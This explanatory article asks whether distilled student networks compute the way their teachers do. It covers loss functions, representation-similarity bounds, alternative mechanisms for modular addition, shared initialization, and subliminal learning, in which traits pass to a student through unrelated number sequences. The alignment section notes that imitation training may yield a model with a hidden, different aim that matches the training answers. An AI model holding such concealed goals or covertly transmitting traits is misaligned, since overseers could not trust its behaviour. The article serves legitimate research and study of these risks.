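# Do distilled students compute the way their teachers do? Comparing the internals of student and teacher networks

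## Distillation, and three ways two models can be alike

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly for compression, because a small network that imitates a large one often performs nearly as well and costs less to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual form. It built on work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had compressed a large ensemble of models into a single small one.

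In the 2015 paper, Hinton and colleagues also preferred to think of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, though people tend to identify it with the network's weights. A quite different network could implement the same mapping just as well. On this view, a student that reproduces the mapping has everything worth having. The standard training procedure does not determine whether the student computes the mapping by the same internal steps as its teacher.

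### The distillation loss

A language model picks the next token (a word or a piece of one) by first computing a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are its logits. The softmax function turns logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. Suppose the teacher's logits for three candidate tokens are 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the unlikely tokens now have enough probability to affect training.

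That weight is useful because a teacher's wrong answers are informative. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that has only a tiny chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Such ratios reflect how the teacher generalizes, and the label "BMW" alone doesn't include them.

The student's loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and its own probabilities q:

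KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. A student with logits 3, 2 and 1 has probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, which puts it about 0.12 nats from the teacher above (nats are the unit for natural logarithms). A student with logits 14, 12 and 10 would have a loss of exactly zero, although none of its logits equals the teacher's, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So even at the last step before the output, two models can have different numbers and still produce the same probabilities. Many papers write the loss as a cross-entropy instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that this makes no difference, because the cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student.

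In the original method, both networks run at the same raised temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. Where correct labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add a second term, with a smaller weight, that rewards predicting them. The gradients from the teacher's softened probabilities shrink as 1/T², so they multiply that part of the loss by T² to keep the balance between the two terms. At very high temperatures, distillation reduces to minimizing the squared difference between the two sets of logits, provided each set has a mean of zero. At lower temperatures, the loss depends little on logits far below the average, which may be an advantage because the teacher's own training hardly constrained them.

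Their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, give a sense of how much a student can learn from its teacher's outputs. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they corrected its bias against that class. It had learned most of what it needed to recognize threes from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

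### Where the training text comes from

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so distillation requires text as well as a loss function. There are three common arrangements.

Developers can run both models over existing text and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. This requires access to the teacher's logits. In *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) classify this as "white-box" distillation, their term for methods that use the teacher's internal data.

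The teacher can also generate text, which the student then trains on like any other text. The student gets only the token the teacher produced at each position, without the teacher's probabilities. This option remains when a company offers its model only through an API.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. Song and Zheng motivate it with the example of a student that makes a wrong step halfway through a maths solution. The teacher's solution doesn't contain that mistake, so it doesn't show how to continue from it. If a student has learned only from the teacher's solutions, small errors can compound, and in the worst case the total error can grow with the square of the output length.

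On-policy methods often use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the student and teacher in the formula. Forward KL penalizes a student for giving little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalizes it for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Song and Zheng illustrate the difference with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can produce only one. Forward KL spreads the student's peak across both, while reverse KL puts it on one. The choice of loss therefore affects which approximation a student learns when it is too small to copy its teacher exactly.

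None of these losses directly measures anything inside either model. Some methods add a term that does, usually the squared distance between the two models' activations at chosen intermediate layers, after a learned map converts the student's activations to the teacher's dimensions. Yang and colleagues call this hint-based distillation.

### GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 and their parts

Much of the close work on students' internals uses one small pair of models, which is also the running example here. The teacher is the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) gives the exact count as 124,439,808, though some papers still print 117 million.

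GPT-2 is a transformer. Each token enters it as a vector of 768 numbers and passes through all 12 layers as the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is a running sum. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) explains that one product of a head's weight matrices determines which tokens the head draws on, and another determines what it writes into the stream. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits.

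A model's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations at that layer. A feature is a direction in the representation that stands for some property, such as "this number is a year". A circuit is a set of heads and MLPs, with their connections, that carries out a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 that completes sentences like "Anna and Tom left the shop, and Tom handed the keys to" with the name that has appeared only once.

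To find out what a component causes, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes a component's activation, often by replacing it with an average, and measures how far performance falls. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another input. For example, a researcher might change the names in a sentence, copy one head's activation from the original run into the new one, and check whether the model returns to its original answer, "Anna". A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's representations, without intervening on the model. Its success shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether later parts of the model use it.

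The student is DistilGPT-2, from the AI company Hugging Face. It has 6 layers and 82 million parameters, with the same 768-number stream and 12 heads per layer as the teacher. Halving the depth removes only a third of the parameters because the embedding tables, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, hold about 39 million and keep their full size. Hugging Face's model card, *DistilGPT2*, lists the training data as OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the text GPT-2 was trained on. It reports a perplexity of 21.1 on the WikiText-103 benchmark, against the teacher's 16.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

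Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, describe DistilGPT-2 as initialized from every other layer of GPT-2. The method comes from an earlier model, DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) made by halving the language model BERT in the same way, as described in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. When they started from random weights instead, the score on GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, fell by 3.69 points, more than when they removed any single term of the training loss.

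One of those terms, worth 1.46 points, rewarded the student for aligning the directions of its hidden vectors with the teacher's. It is unclear whether DistilGPT-2's training included this term. Hugging Face calls the procedure only "similar" to DistilBERT's, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka mention only a language-modelling term and a distillation term. In any case, DistilGPT-2 started with half of its teacher's layers, so a resemblance between the two need not come from imitating outputs.

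### Same outputs, same representations, same mechanism

Saying that a student "has learned what its teacher knows" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

*Same outputs.* On some set of inputs, the student's probabilities are close to the teacher's. The set of inputs is part of the claim.

A student and teacher can have *the same representations up to a change of coordinates*. This means that, given the same inputs, the student's vectors at some layer match the teacher's at some layer after a transformation such as a rotation. The transformation is allowed because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Heads and MLPs read and write the stream through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and building the opposite rotation into the matrices would change the numbers at every layer but leave the outputs identical. (Layer normalization,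 a rescaling step, requires some extra adjustment.) For this reason, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score that runs from 0 to 1, ignores rotations and uniform rescaling.

Two models have the *same mechanism* if the same causal steps lead from input to output in both, so that ablating or patching corresponding parts has corresponding effects.

A toy example shows the difference between them. Suppose a model has to recognize stop signs, and in the data every stop sign is red and octagonal, while no other sign is red or octagonal. Let a be 1 if a sign is red and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if it is octagonal and 0 if not. The teacher uses both cues, with a logit of 10a + 10b − 15 for "stop" and a fixed logit of 0 for "not stop". The student uses only colour, and its logit for "stop" is 20a − 15.

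| Sign | In the data? | Teacher's logit | Student's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Blue circle | yes | −15 | −15 |
| Red triangle | no | −5 | 5 |
| Blue octagon | no | −5 | −15 |

On the data, the outputs are identical and the KL divergence is zero at any temperature. The representations match too. The teacher holds two numbers, a and b, and the student holds only a, but a always equals b in the data, so the teacher's points lie on a line and CKA is exactly 1. A linear probe for octagonal shape would succeed on the student because redness predicts shape perfectly. The difference appears only when redness and shape are separated, either by an input such as a red triangle or by an ablation. Setting b to zero while the teacher processes an ordinary stop sign lowers its logit from 5 to −5, but the student has no shape detector to ablate.

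Comparing representations on odd signs as well would reveal the difference between this student and the teacher, but it would miss a student that also computes b and never uses it. That student's vectors would match the teacher's on every possible sign, and it would still mistake a red triangle for a stop sign. Similar representations alone cannot establish that two models share a mechanism, however varied the inputs.

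Students like the colour-only one seem to occur. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) cites experiments by Wu and colleagues in which standard distillation often led students to rely on spurious correlations. The running pair shows a different mismatch, with similar representations but different behaviour. Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched each DistilGPT-2 layer with the GPT-2 layer at the same relative depth and found a mean CKA of 0.92, yet on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, the student favours the right name 35% of the time and the teacher 95%. The comparison is loose because they computed CKA on different inputs from the naming test, using short children's stories and averaging over the tokens of each story. Still, it shows that a high similarity score on general text does not guarantee any particular ability, let alone the circuit behind it.

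### Why it matters for alignment, and the order of the checks

The question bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In iterated amplification, a well-known alignment proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano, developers start with a slow system under close oversight, such as a person who answers hard questions with help from many copies of a model. They train a fast model to imitate that system's answers, use copies of the fast model as the new helpers, and repeat. The hope is that the fast model acquires the slow system's aims along with its answers. But imitation training rewards a model for matching answers on the training questions, and a model with a different aim would score just as well if that aim led to the same answers on those questions.

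Someone comparing a particular teacher and student can start with their outputs and ask what a close match proves. The training history comes next, because a shared initialization changes how to read every later measurement. Layerwise similarity scores follow, though they mean little without a baseline from unrelated networks. The next checks are causal, first moving part of one model into the other to see whether it still works, then comparing the two models' circuits for specific tasks. Crosscoders, which find features in several models at once, can show what the student has gained or lost, and a capacity estimate gives an upper bound on how many of the teacher's features a student of that size could hold. If the student's internals don't match the teacher's well enough, developers can try training it to match them directly. The student's goals come last, because inferring anything about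 them from a benign teacher depends on all the earlier results.

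## What matching outputs proves about a student's internals

If a student's outputs match its teacher's exactly on every input, its last representation must match too, up to a linear change of coordinates. Real students match only approximately, which guarantees much less. Neither kind of match determines what the earlier layers compute.

### When the outputs are identical

The result applies to models that end in a softmax over labels. Let f(x) be the model's last representation of an input x, and let g(y) be the output vector for label y, which is one column of the final matrix. In GPT-2, x is the text so far, f(x) is a vector of 768 numbers, and the labels are roughly 50,000 tokens, each with its own g(y). A label's logit is the dot product f(x)·g(y).

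Suppose a second model, with last representation f′(x) and output vectors g′(y), uses the same labels as the first and gives each label the same probability as the first does on every input. Suppose also that both representations have m dimensions. If the first model meets a requirement called the diversity condition, then by the linear identifiability theorem there is an invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every input.

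Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give a short proof. Pick a reference label y₀. The logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y₀|x) equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), because the softmax denominator cancels. Identical probabilities have identical ratios, so for every label

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

We can choose m labels and make their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, then build L′ from the same labels in the second model. The m equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible, multiplying both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same for every input.

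The first half of the diversity condition is that the difference vectors span all m dimensions, which makes an invertible L possible. Otherwise, some direction in f(x) would have no effect on any probability, and the two models could differ along that direction while producing the same outputs. Spanning m dimensions requires at least m + 1 labels. GPT-2 has far more tokens than dimensions, but an image classifier with ten classes and a 512-number final layer cannot meet the condition.

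The representations f(x) must also span all m dimensions as x ranges over the data, which guarantees that A is invertible. The stop-sign models from the previous section fail both requirements, because two labels supply only one difference vector and the data never separate colour from shape.

When the theorem applies, any linear probe that works on the teacher's last representation has an equivalent on the student's, because w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x). This holds even if the models differ in depth and architecture. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 meet the theorem's requirements for vocabulary and width, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because their different perplexities show that their output distributions differ.

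### When the outputs are only close

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have nearly identical outputs, as measured by KL divergence, without having nearly equivalent representations. For any KL divergence, however small, they can construct two models that are at least that close even though no linear map relates their last representations.

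The construction is simple enough to try with four labels and two dimensions. Let the teacher's output vectors for "car", "lorry", "carrot" and "turnip" point east, north, west and south, each with length 10. Its last representation of a picture is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the right label. The student is the same except that lorries and carrots have swapped places, in both the output vectors and the representations. For a picture of a car, the two models give:

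| Label | Teacher's logit | Student's logit | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Lorry | 0 | −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |
| Carrot | −10 | 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 |
| Turnip | 0 | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The KL divergence is about 0.00045 nats, and it is the same for pictures of the other three. But the teacher assigns a lorry about 22,000 times the probability of a carrot, and the student does the reverse. Hinton and colleagues valued these ratios between wrong answers in distillation. The geometry also differs, because the teacher's cars are opposite its carrots, while the student's cars are at right angles to its carrots. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. Doubling the length of the output vectors reduces the divergence to 0.00000004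 nats without changing the representations.

KL divergence misses this because it weights each token's error by the teacher's probability for that token. If a student gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁹ where the teacher gives it 10⁻⁶, the log-probability is off by 6.9, but the divergence rises by only about 6 millionths of a nat. The opposite mistake, 10⁻⁶ where the teacher gives 10⁻⁹, adds about 1 millionth. Making the first mistake on 10,000 tokens at once would add only about 0.06 nats.

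The problem also arises outside distillation. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues also show that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on a dataset with one label per input and still have representations that no linear map relates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found classifiers with similarly good performance but substantially different representations, apparently for much the same reason as in their construction. In their experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks tended to learn more similar representations. Representations can therefore differ when the KL divergence is low, but they don't have to.

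### Measuring distance between logits

The 2026 paper measures closeness in a way that counts every label equally. Softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits, so one first subtracts the mean from each model's logits on each input. With u and u′ for the results, the squared logit distance is

d² = average over x of Σᵢ (uᵢ(x) − u′ᵢ(x))²

The student with logits 14, 12 and 10 is at distance zero from the previous section's teacher, which has logits 4, 2 and 0. The student with logits 3, 2 and 1 has a d² of 2. In the cars and carrots example, d² is 200. Doubling the length of the output vectors raises d² to 800, even though the KL divergence falls.

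To connect this distance to representations, Nielsen and colleagues use canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the pair of directions, one in each model's representation space, along which the two models' representations of the same inputs correlate most strongly. It repeats this with the remaining directions until it has m correlations. Their average, the mean CCA, is 1 only when a linear map relates the two sets of representations. Applying an invertible linear map to either set doesn't change the mean CCA, so CCA is more permissive than CKA.

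In the car example, the best pair of directions has a correlation of 1, because both models put cars and turnips on one side and lorries and carrots on the other. The second pair has a correlation of 0, so the mean CCA is 0.5 no matter how small the KL divergence becomes.

A small logit distance rules out such cases:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

Here μ is the variance of the teacher's logits along the one of their m directions in which they vary least. If the logits barely vary in that direction, μ is small and the guarantee is weak. In the example, m is 2 and μ is 100, so a d² below 20 would guarantee a mean CCA above 0.9, but the actual d² is 200, which guarantees nothing.

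A similar bound applies to concepts, defined here as properties that a linear probe can read from the teacher's last representation. The smaller the logit distance, the more closely the best probe on the student must reproduce the teacher's version of the concept.

Since most distillation minimizes KL divergence, it would be convenient if a low divergence also limited the logit distance. It does, but only if neither model ever gives any label a probability below some minimum τ, with τ less than 1/3:

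d² ≤ (4 log(τ)²/τ) × KL

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats would be a close match, but with τ = 10⁻⁵ it makes the right-hand side about 530,000. If that total were spread evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, every logit could be wrong by more than 3. At 768 dimensions, the CCA bound would guarantee nothing unless the teacher's logits had a variance above 690 even in their least varied direction.

The assumed minimum probability is also unrealistically high. The average probability over 50,000 tokens is only 2 × 10⁻⁵, and language models give many tokens much less than that. If τ is 10⁻⁹, the limit on d² becomes 17 billion. Nielsen and colleagues show that a better proof could improve the bound's dependence on τ only by logarithmic factors. In their example, one model gives a label a probability of τ and another gives it 2τ. The KL divergence between these models is tiny in both directions, so the reverse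 KL common in on-policy distillation has the same weakness.

### Training students on logits

If KL divergence is the wrong guide to representations, a student trained to minimize the logit distance should resemble its teacher more closely. Nielsen and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper on three datasets:

- a synthetic set with seven labels, where the models' last representation has 2 dimensions;
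- CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, with 50 dimensions;
- SUB, which has artificial bird images in 33 classes, with 10 dimensions. Each image also has one of 33 attribute values, such as a particular crest colour.

They trained five teachers on each dataset and distilled each teacher into students using three losses, with five random seeds per loss. The losses were KL divergence, squared logit distance, and the absolute differences between logits. Teachers and students shared an architecture except on CIFAR-100, where they differed in size.

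| Dataset | Student's loss | Label accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Probe accuracy on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 | n/a |
| Synthetic | Squared logit | 99.9% | 0.999 | n/a |
| Synthetic | Absolute logit | 99.9% | 0.999 | n/a |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 0.52 | n/a |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit | 49.3% | 0.76 | n/a |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit | 49.2% | 0.77 | n/a |
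| SUB | KL | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB | Squared logit | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |
| SUB | Absolute logit | 92% | 0.99 | 75% |

The most striking result is on SUB, where the teachers were trained to make the attributes linearly readable. A probe on a teacher identified the correct attribute 92% of the time. On the KL-trained students, a probe did little better than chance (3%), although these students were slightly better than the teachers at naming the bird. The teacher's logits contained the attribute information, because under the diversity condition the logits linearly determine the last representation. The pattern held when the students' dimensions varied from 2 to the teacher's 10, with the KL-trained students quickly reaching the teacher's label accuracy but still doing badly on attributes.

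Label accuracy would not have revealed this. But these results are weaker evidence about students that match their teachers' full output distributions. On the synthetic data and on SUB, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it. Part of the gap in similarity may therefore come from how well each loss trains a network, rather than from how much a student's internals can differ from its teacher's at a given KL divergence.

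A student trained to match logits has to learn even the teacher's preferences among very unlikely labels, some of which may be noise. For this reason, Hinton and colleagues thought lower temperatures might have an advantage.

Nielsen and colleagues ran no distillation experiments on language models, where the vocabulary is much larger and the diversity condition is easier to meet. They acknowledge that their bounds do not explain why other researchers have observed linearly similar representations in models trained with cross-entropy. They suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may produce the similarity.

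Most of the theory also requires the student and teacher to have equal widths, although students are often narrower. One partial result covers unequal widths, and it implies that a narrower student can reach a small logit distance only if the teacher's logits vary little in the directions the student cannot represent. More importantly, all of these results concern the last representation. The function f stands for the whole network up to that point, and the proof doesn't restrict how a model computes it.

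### One function, several mechanisms

Networks can produce the same outputs and still compute them differently, as modular addition shows. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Many of the networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, but they used the circle in different ways.

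The "clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had already found in such networks, adds angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each number as a cosine and a sine, so it adds angles through identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention can do. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logit for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. A network can use several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order and its own value of w.

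The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is close to the centre of the clock face, in the direction of 15°. All other pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Doubling the angle gives 30°, as before. The network can do this without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and ordinary MLP units can easily compute absolute values.

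Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The pizza algorithm's logits therefore have an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Networks compensate by combining circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only some of a pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The full pizza and clock networks were both perfectly accurate.

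Measurements on the trained networks told the clock and pizza algorithms apart. A pizza network starts by averaging its two inputs, so a small change to either input should affect the logits in the same way. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in a network with its attention held constant and 0.33 in one with normal attention. When a single circle was isolated in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its logits, while the clock formula accounted for 75%.

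Attention strength largely determined which algorithm the networks learned. Zhong and colleagues varied it continuously and saw a sharp change from pizza to clock as it increased. In wider networks, the change occurred at a higher attention strength. Other algorithms are also possible, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

A student distilled only from a clock teacher's answers can match them equally well with either algorithm, because both give the same answers. The teacher's logits contain more information, since only a pizza network's logits depend on how far apart the two numbers are. But even a perfect match to a pizza teacher's logits would not establish that the student averages its inputs. A student with enough layers could add the angles by multiplication and then apply the factor that depends on the distance between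 the numbers. Its KL divergence from the teacher would then be zero even though its intermediate steps were different.

Whether clock and pizza are different mechanisms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines a pizza network and finds the same general strategy as in a clock network. In both, neurons form clusters, each with its own frequency. The response of a neuron with frequency 15 repeats about every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so if it responds strongly to one number, it also responds to the numbers four places away on either side. Each cluster narrows down the answer, and the clusters' combined contributions to the logits single it out. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. A researcher who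 removed one whole cluster from each network might therefore see similar effects, while interventions inside a cluster would reveal the difference.

A further difficulty is that even a single network may have more than one mechanistic explanation that meets the usual standards. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and it can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

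In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, researchers found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with several valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. They also started from candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate variables. To test a match, they changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at several locations in the same network.

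These networks are tiny, and the results do not show how often the problem occurs in a model like GPT-2, where nobody can list all the alternatives. Still, the results complicate any comparison of circuits. If a researcher finds one circuit in the teacher and a different one in the student, the two models may still work the same way, because the search could have returned either circuit from either model. Repeating the search on the teacher alone would give some idea of how much the search results vary.

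## Checking whether student and teacher share an initialization

A student that starts from its teacher's weights has many of the teacher's internal mechanisms before distillation begins. Researchers therefore need to know how the student was initialized before they credit distillation with any resemblance between the two models.

### Sorting pairs by origin

Each student in this table got its starting weights from a different place:

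| Teacher | Student | Student's starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | Every other layer of the teacher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | The teacher with parts removed |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | The weights from which the teacher's own training started |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | A Qwen model unrelated to the teacher |

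Nvidia made one version of Llama-3.1-Minitron by removing layers and another by making every layer narrower. It then distilled the original model into each pruned version.

The same student appears in the last two rows because whether a student and teacher share an initialization depends on the pair. DeepSeek trained this student, a small Qwen model, on text written by DeepSeek-R1, whose weights come from a much larger DeepSeek model. Other researchers later improved the student with reinforcement learning and called the new model JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) describes distilling JustRL back into that student.

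Model names don't reliably show where a model's weights came from. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B belong to the same family, but they have different shapes, so they could share starting weights only if someone had cut one out of the other. Documentation can also be wrong. PolyPythia is a set of small language models, some of which were supposed to differ only in their random starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released models did not use different seeds for those weights, and had to train new models.

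Comparing the weights directly is therefore useful. One of GPT-2's MLP matrices has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million. Two random matrices of that size, treated as long vectors, usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.001 of zero, so a value of 0.5 would be very strong evidence of a common origin. The scaling factors in layer normalization are unsuitable for this test because they are mostly positive, so even unrelated models have a high cosine similarity.

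### Subliminal learning

Much of the evidence that starting weights affect distillation comes from subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from outputs unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In one experiment, they prompted GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, filtered out any reference to owls, and trained a student on the rest. The student chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral model, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) summarize the work and note that students with a different base model from the teacher's did not learn the trait.

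*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat in 3.1% of answers, a student of an unbiased teacher in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that links the effect to a shared start. Let z(θ) be the list of all the outputs the student will imitate, computed with weights θ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs, which gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. Both models start at θ₀, and the teacher's training moves it to θ₀ + Δ. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs have changed by

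z(θ₀ + Δ) − z(θ₀) ≈ JΔ

The student is still at θ₀. Suppose its loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of that loss is Jᵀ(z(θ₀) − z(θ₀ + Δ)), or about −JᵀJΔ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore moves the student by

δ ≈ ηJᵀJΔ

and the inner product of the two updates is

Δ·δ ≈ ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The inputs affect J, but a squared length can't be negative, so the result holds even if the inputs are random noise. Using KL divergence as the loss adds a matrix between Jᵀ and J, but this doesn't change the sign.

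Suppose Δ was one small gradient step on some objective, such as answering "owl". Then the student's step also reduces the student's loss on that objective, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order, even though the student's training data never mention owls.

The derivation uses the shared initialization twice. First, the student's initial outputs equal the teacher's original outputs, so the initial difference between student and teacher is only the change from the teacher's training. Second, the same J describes both how the teacher's outputs changed and how the student's weights respond. If the student starts from different weights, with its own derivative matrix K, the initial difference also includes the gap between the two models' original outputs. Even without that gap, the inner product would be ηΔᵀKᵀJΔ, which can be negative.

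A model with two weights, a and b, shows how little the theorem guarantees. Suppose its only visible output is 2a + b, and the teacher raises a by 0.1, which raises the output by 0.2. A student that trains until its output matches will have raised a by 0.08 and b by 0.04, so its weights will differ from the teacher's. If the teacher had instead raised a by 0.1 and lowered b by 0.2, the output would not have changed, so the student would have learned nothing.

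### What happens after the first step

The theorem covers a single small step, but real distillation takes thousands. Researchers have studied longer training with digit classifiers. They give a network extra outputs alongside the ten for digits and train the teacher only on the ten. The student then learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without seeing any digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

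In Li and colleagues' version, a student that began with the teacher's starting weights classified 75.16% of handwritten digits correctly after training. With different starting weights, accuracy was 9.52%, about chance. The first student learned through the layers that feed both sets of outputs. It still reached 73.11% when only those layers could change, but stayed at chance when they were frozen.

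*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports a lower average of 55.28%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. At each step, the researchers compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The inner product of the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075. So the student's training at any one step was almost unrelated to digit recognition, but a slight bias toward it added up over many steps.

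A shared start does not always produce transfer, even in small networks. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and clothing, then trained a copy of each, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the unaltered network and imitated only the teacher's digit outputs. In a narrow MLP, the student confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as its teacher, while in convolutional networks the student hardly ever did. They estimated that the digit outputs revealed about 11% of the relevant change in the teacher's weights for the MLP and nearly none for the convolutional networks. They also found that transfer weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the shared start, because J no longer described the teacher's changes well.

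The choice of inputs also affects the result, although the theorem holds for any inputs. In Li and colleagues' cat experiments, students trained on random-number prompts named the cat 90.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for gibberish and 34.3% for medical questions.

### The steering-vector account

The owl experiment doesn't quite fit the theorem, because its teacher was given a prompt rather than new weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It argues that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts mainly as a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a bias term, so a prompted teacher can behave much like a teacher with slightly different weights.

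The teacher's vector is the average difference between its activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. The student's vector is the average change in its activations during training. The cosine between these vectors rose steadily as the students trained, but stayed around 0.1 for students of a neutral teacher.

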